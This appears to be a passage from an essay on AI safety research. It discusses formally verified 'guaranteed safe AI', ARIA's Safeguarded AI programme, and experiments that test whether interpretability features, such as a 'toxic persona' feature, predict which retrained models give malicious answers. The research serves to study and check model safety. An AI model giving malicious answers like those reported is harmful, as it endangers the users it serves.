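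In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the phenomenon by training. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He also acknowledges that nobody can predict, by analysing how GPT-5.6 works, how often it solves simple maths problems, so people have to run the model and count.

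### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs, or at least provable bounds, for systems that act in the world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof can be about the system's actions, so nobody has to understand the system's concepts.

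Vague concepts can also appear in the specification, which states what must be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of specification by how much safety they would provide. Logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts such as harm rank near the middle. A theorem about such a formula could be correct, but it would be about whatever the network recognises as harm. They warn that a stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in ordinary situations and fail once a system optimises for it. One alternative is to prove a stricter condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary, such as that the system has no incentive to influence the outside world.

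Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says he thinks some formal verification proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours formally verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

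Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee weakens quickly. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. That seems right, but an accurate model inside a neural network may be no easier to read than the feature in GPT-4o, and a verifier has to be able to reason about the model.

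The approach is much more convincing for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building computers that provably cannot be logged into without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a network that learned to add. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, but people can use the program instead.

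The largest effort of this kind, the Safeguarded AI programme funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has moved in the same direction. Dalrymple, who started the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had improved so quickly that specialised systems for writing proofs were no longer worth funding. Ammann, the new programme director, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to general verification tools instead. She also thinks timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely.

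The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Software suits proof for the same reasons knots do. A program has an exact definition, and whether it meets its specification doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. She considers it an open problem whose view of acceptable risk a specification should reflect.

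### Intervention and prediction

No proof is available for the toxic persona feature, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Researchers can change a feature's score and watch what the model does, or they can test the feature's predictions on held-out data. The OpenAI team did both, and found that the feature's activity predicted which retrained models would give malicious answers. As with the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, the results are limited to the cases the researchers tried.

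An intervention can show that changing the direction changes the model's answers to the tested prompts, but the model may not ordinarily rely on that direction, since a large change can push the activations outside their normal range. A successful prediction on held-out data shows that a connection extends to new examples from the same source, but the feature could still be tracking something that accompanies malice in that source, such as a hostile tone.

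Nelson and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their autoencoders for Pythia, using a public set of benchmarks called SAEBench. In the prediction test, a simple classifier used only a few features to identify concepts that people had chosen in advance. The four versions of the autoencoder scored between 90.6% and 90.9%. Yet two runs of the same version shared only about 22 to 31 of 40 active features, depending on the version. High accuracy on held-out text therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the only reasonable set of features, or the right one. Because people chose the concepts, a feature that nobody had thought of also could not have raised the score.

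The interventions were less successful. In one test, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example to recognise professions from biographies in which profession correlates with gender. They then set the features for gender to zero and measure how much the classifier improves, with a score of 1 meaning that it does as well as one trained for the intended task. The standard autoencoder scored 0.381 and the version with the lowest reconstruction error scored 0.293. Another test sets the features for one concept to zero and compares the effect on classifiers for that concept and for others. In the best version, accuracy fell only about 4 percentage points more for the intended concept than for the others. These results are for a small model, and a carefully chosen feature in a larger one may do much better.

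Experiments can still confirm an unnamed concept if the predictions they test don't rely on a name. A researcher could record in advance how much a feature should change the probabilities of particular tokens on new kinds of text, then run the model and compare. Someone else could train a second autoencoder on the same model and check whether a feature with the same effects appears. On Pythia, two runs of the standard autoencoder disagree about roughly 17 of the 40 features active on a typical token, so many features might fail this check.
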